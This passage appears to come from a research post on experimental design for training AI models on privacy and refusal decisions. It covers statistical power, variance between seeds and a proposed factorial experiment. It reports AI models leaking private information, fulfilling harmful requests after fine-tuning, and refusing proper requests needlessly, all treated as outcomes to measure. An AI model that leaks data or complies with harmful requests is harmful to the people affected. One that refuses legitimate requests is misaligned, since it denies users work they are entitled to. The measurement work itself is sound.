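where 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and 0.84 to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.03 and p₂ = 0.05, this gives

7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0475) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,500.

At that size, developers would expect 45 leaks under one order and 75 under the other. With 200 scenarios, they would expect 6 and 10, and would detect the difference only about 17% of the time. They also need a similarly large set of proper requests to measure needless refusals.

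The scenarios must also be independent. Developers might write 300 stories and word each in five ways, giving 1,500 requests. If results for the same story correlate at 0.5, those requests carry only as much information as 500 independent ones. Giving both versions of the assistant the same scenarios recovers some precision, because an unusually hard story then affects both.

This calculation leaves out differences between training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned models five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025). In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%.

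Leak rates near 4% have less room to vary, so suppose their standard deviation between seeds is one percentage point. With one run per condition, the chance of detecting the difference between 3% and 5% falls from 80% to about 24%. With five runs per condition, it is about 70%. Three runs would give only a very rough estimate of how much results vary between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs gave a standard deviation of 4.4 points in accuracy, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7.

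### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have varied the order of examples, the share of borderline cases and the inclusion of reasons together in value training. An experiment could combine three orders (clear cases first, borderline cases first, shuffled), three shares of borderline cases (10%, 30% and 50%), and answers with or without reasons. That makes 18 conditions, or 90 runs with five seeds per condition.

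Every run should start from the same model, which has learned to follow instructions but has had no privacy training. Each should use the same number of examples and updates, and the same constant learning rate. At every stage, half of the requests should call for an answer and half for a refusal, and the borderline ones should come in matched pairs. To keep the amount of text equal, the developers can add neutral detail to the bare verdicts, such as a description of how to submit a request. All runs should finish with the same mixed block.

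Each condition has only five runs, but averaging over the other choices gives each order 30 of the 90 runs. If results vary by one point between seeds, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.8 points between two orders. It could reliably detect that one order's advantage depends on the share of borderline cases only if that advantage changed by about 2 points or more from one share to another.

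The developers should decide before training how they will interpret the results.

| Result on new situations | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Clear-first training makes fewer errors than shuffled training, mainly when answers lack reasons | Starting with clear cases, because they reveal the relevant feature |
| Borderline-first training makes fewer errors than shuffled training, even after the final block | Starting with hard cases, because clear ones teach too simple a rule |
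| The orders differ by less than one point, and the margin of uncertainty also stays within one point | Shuffling, because order hardly matters |
| Shares of 30% and 50% do better than 10% under every order | Spending effort on the mix instead of the order |
| A share of 10% does as well as the others | Writing a few good borderline cases |
| Reasons reduce errors under every order and share | Spending effort on the answers |

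Several of these results could occur together. The developers should count a lower leak rate as an improvement only if needless refusals rise by no more than they agreed to accept. They should also repeat the most important comparison on a second model, because 90 runs from one starting point show only how that model learns. If 90 runs are too many, they could leave out the 30% share and do 60, but they would not learn whether a middle share works better than either extreme.
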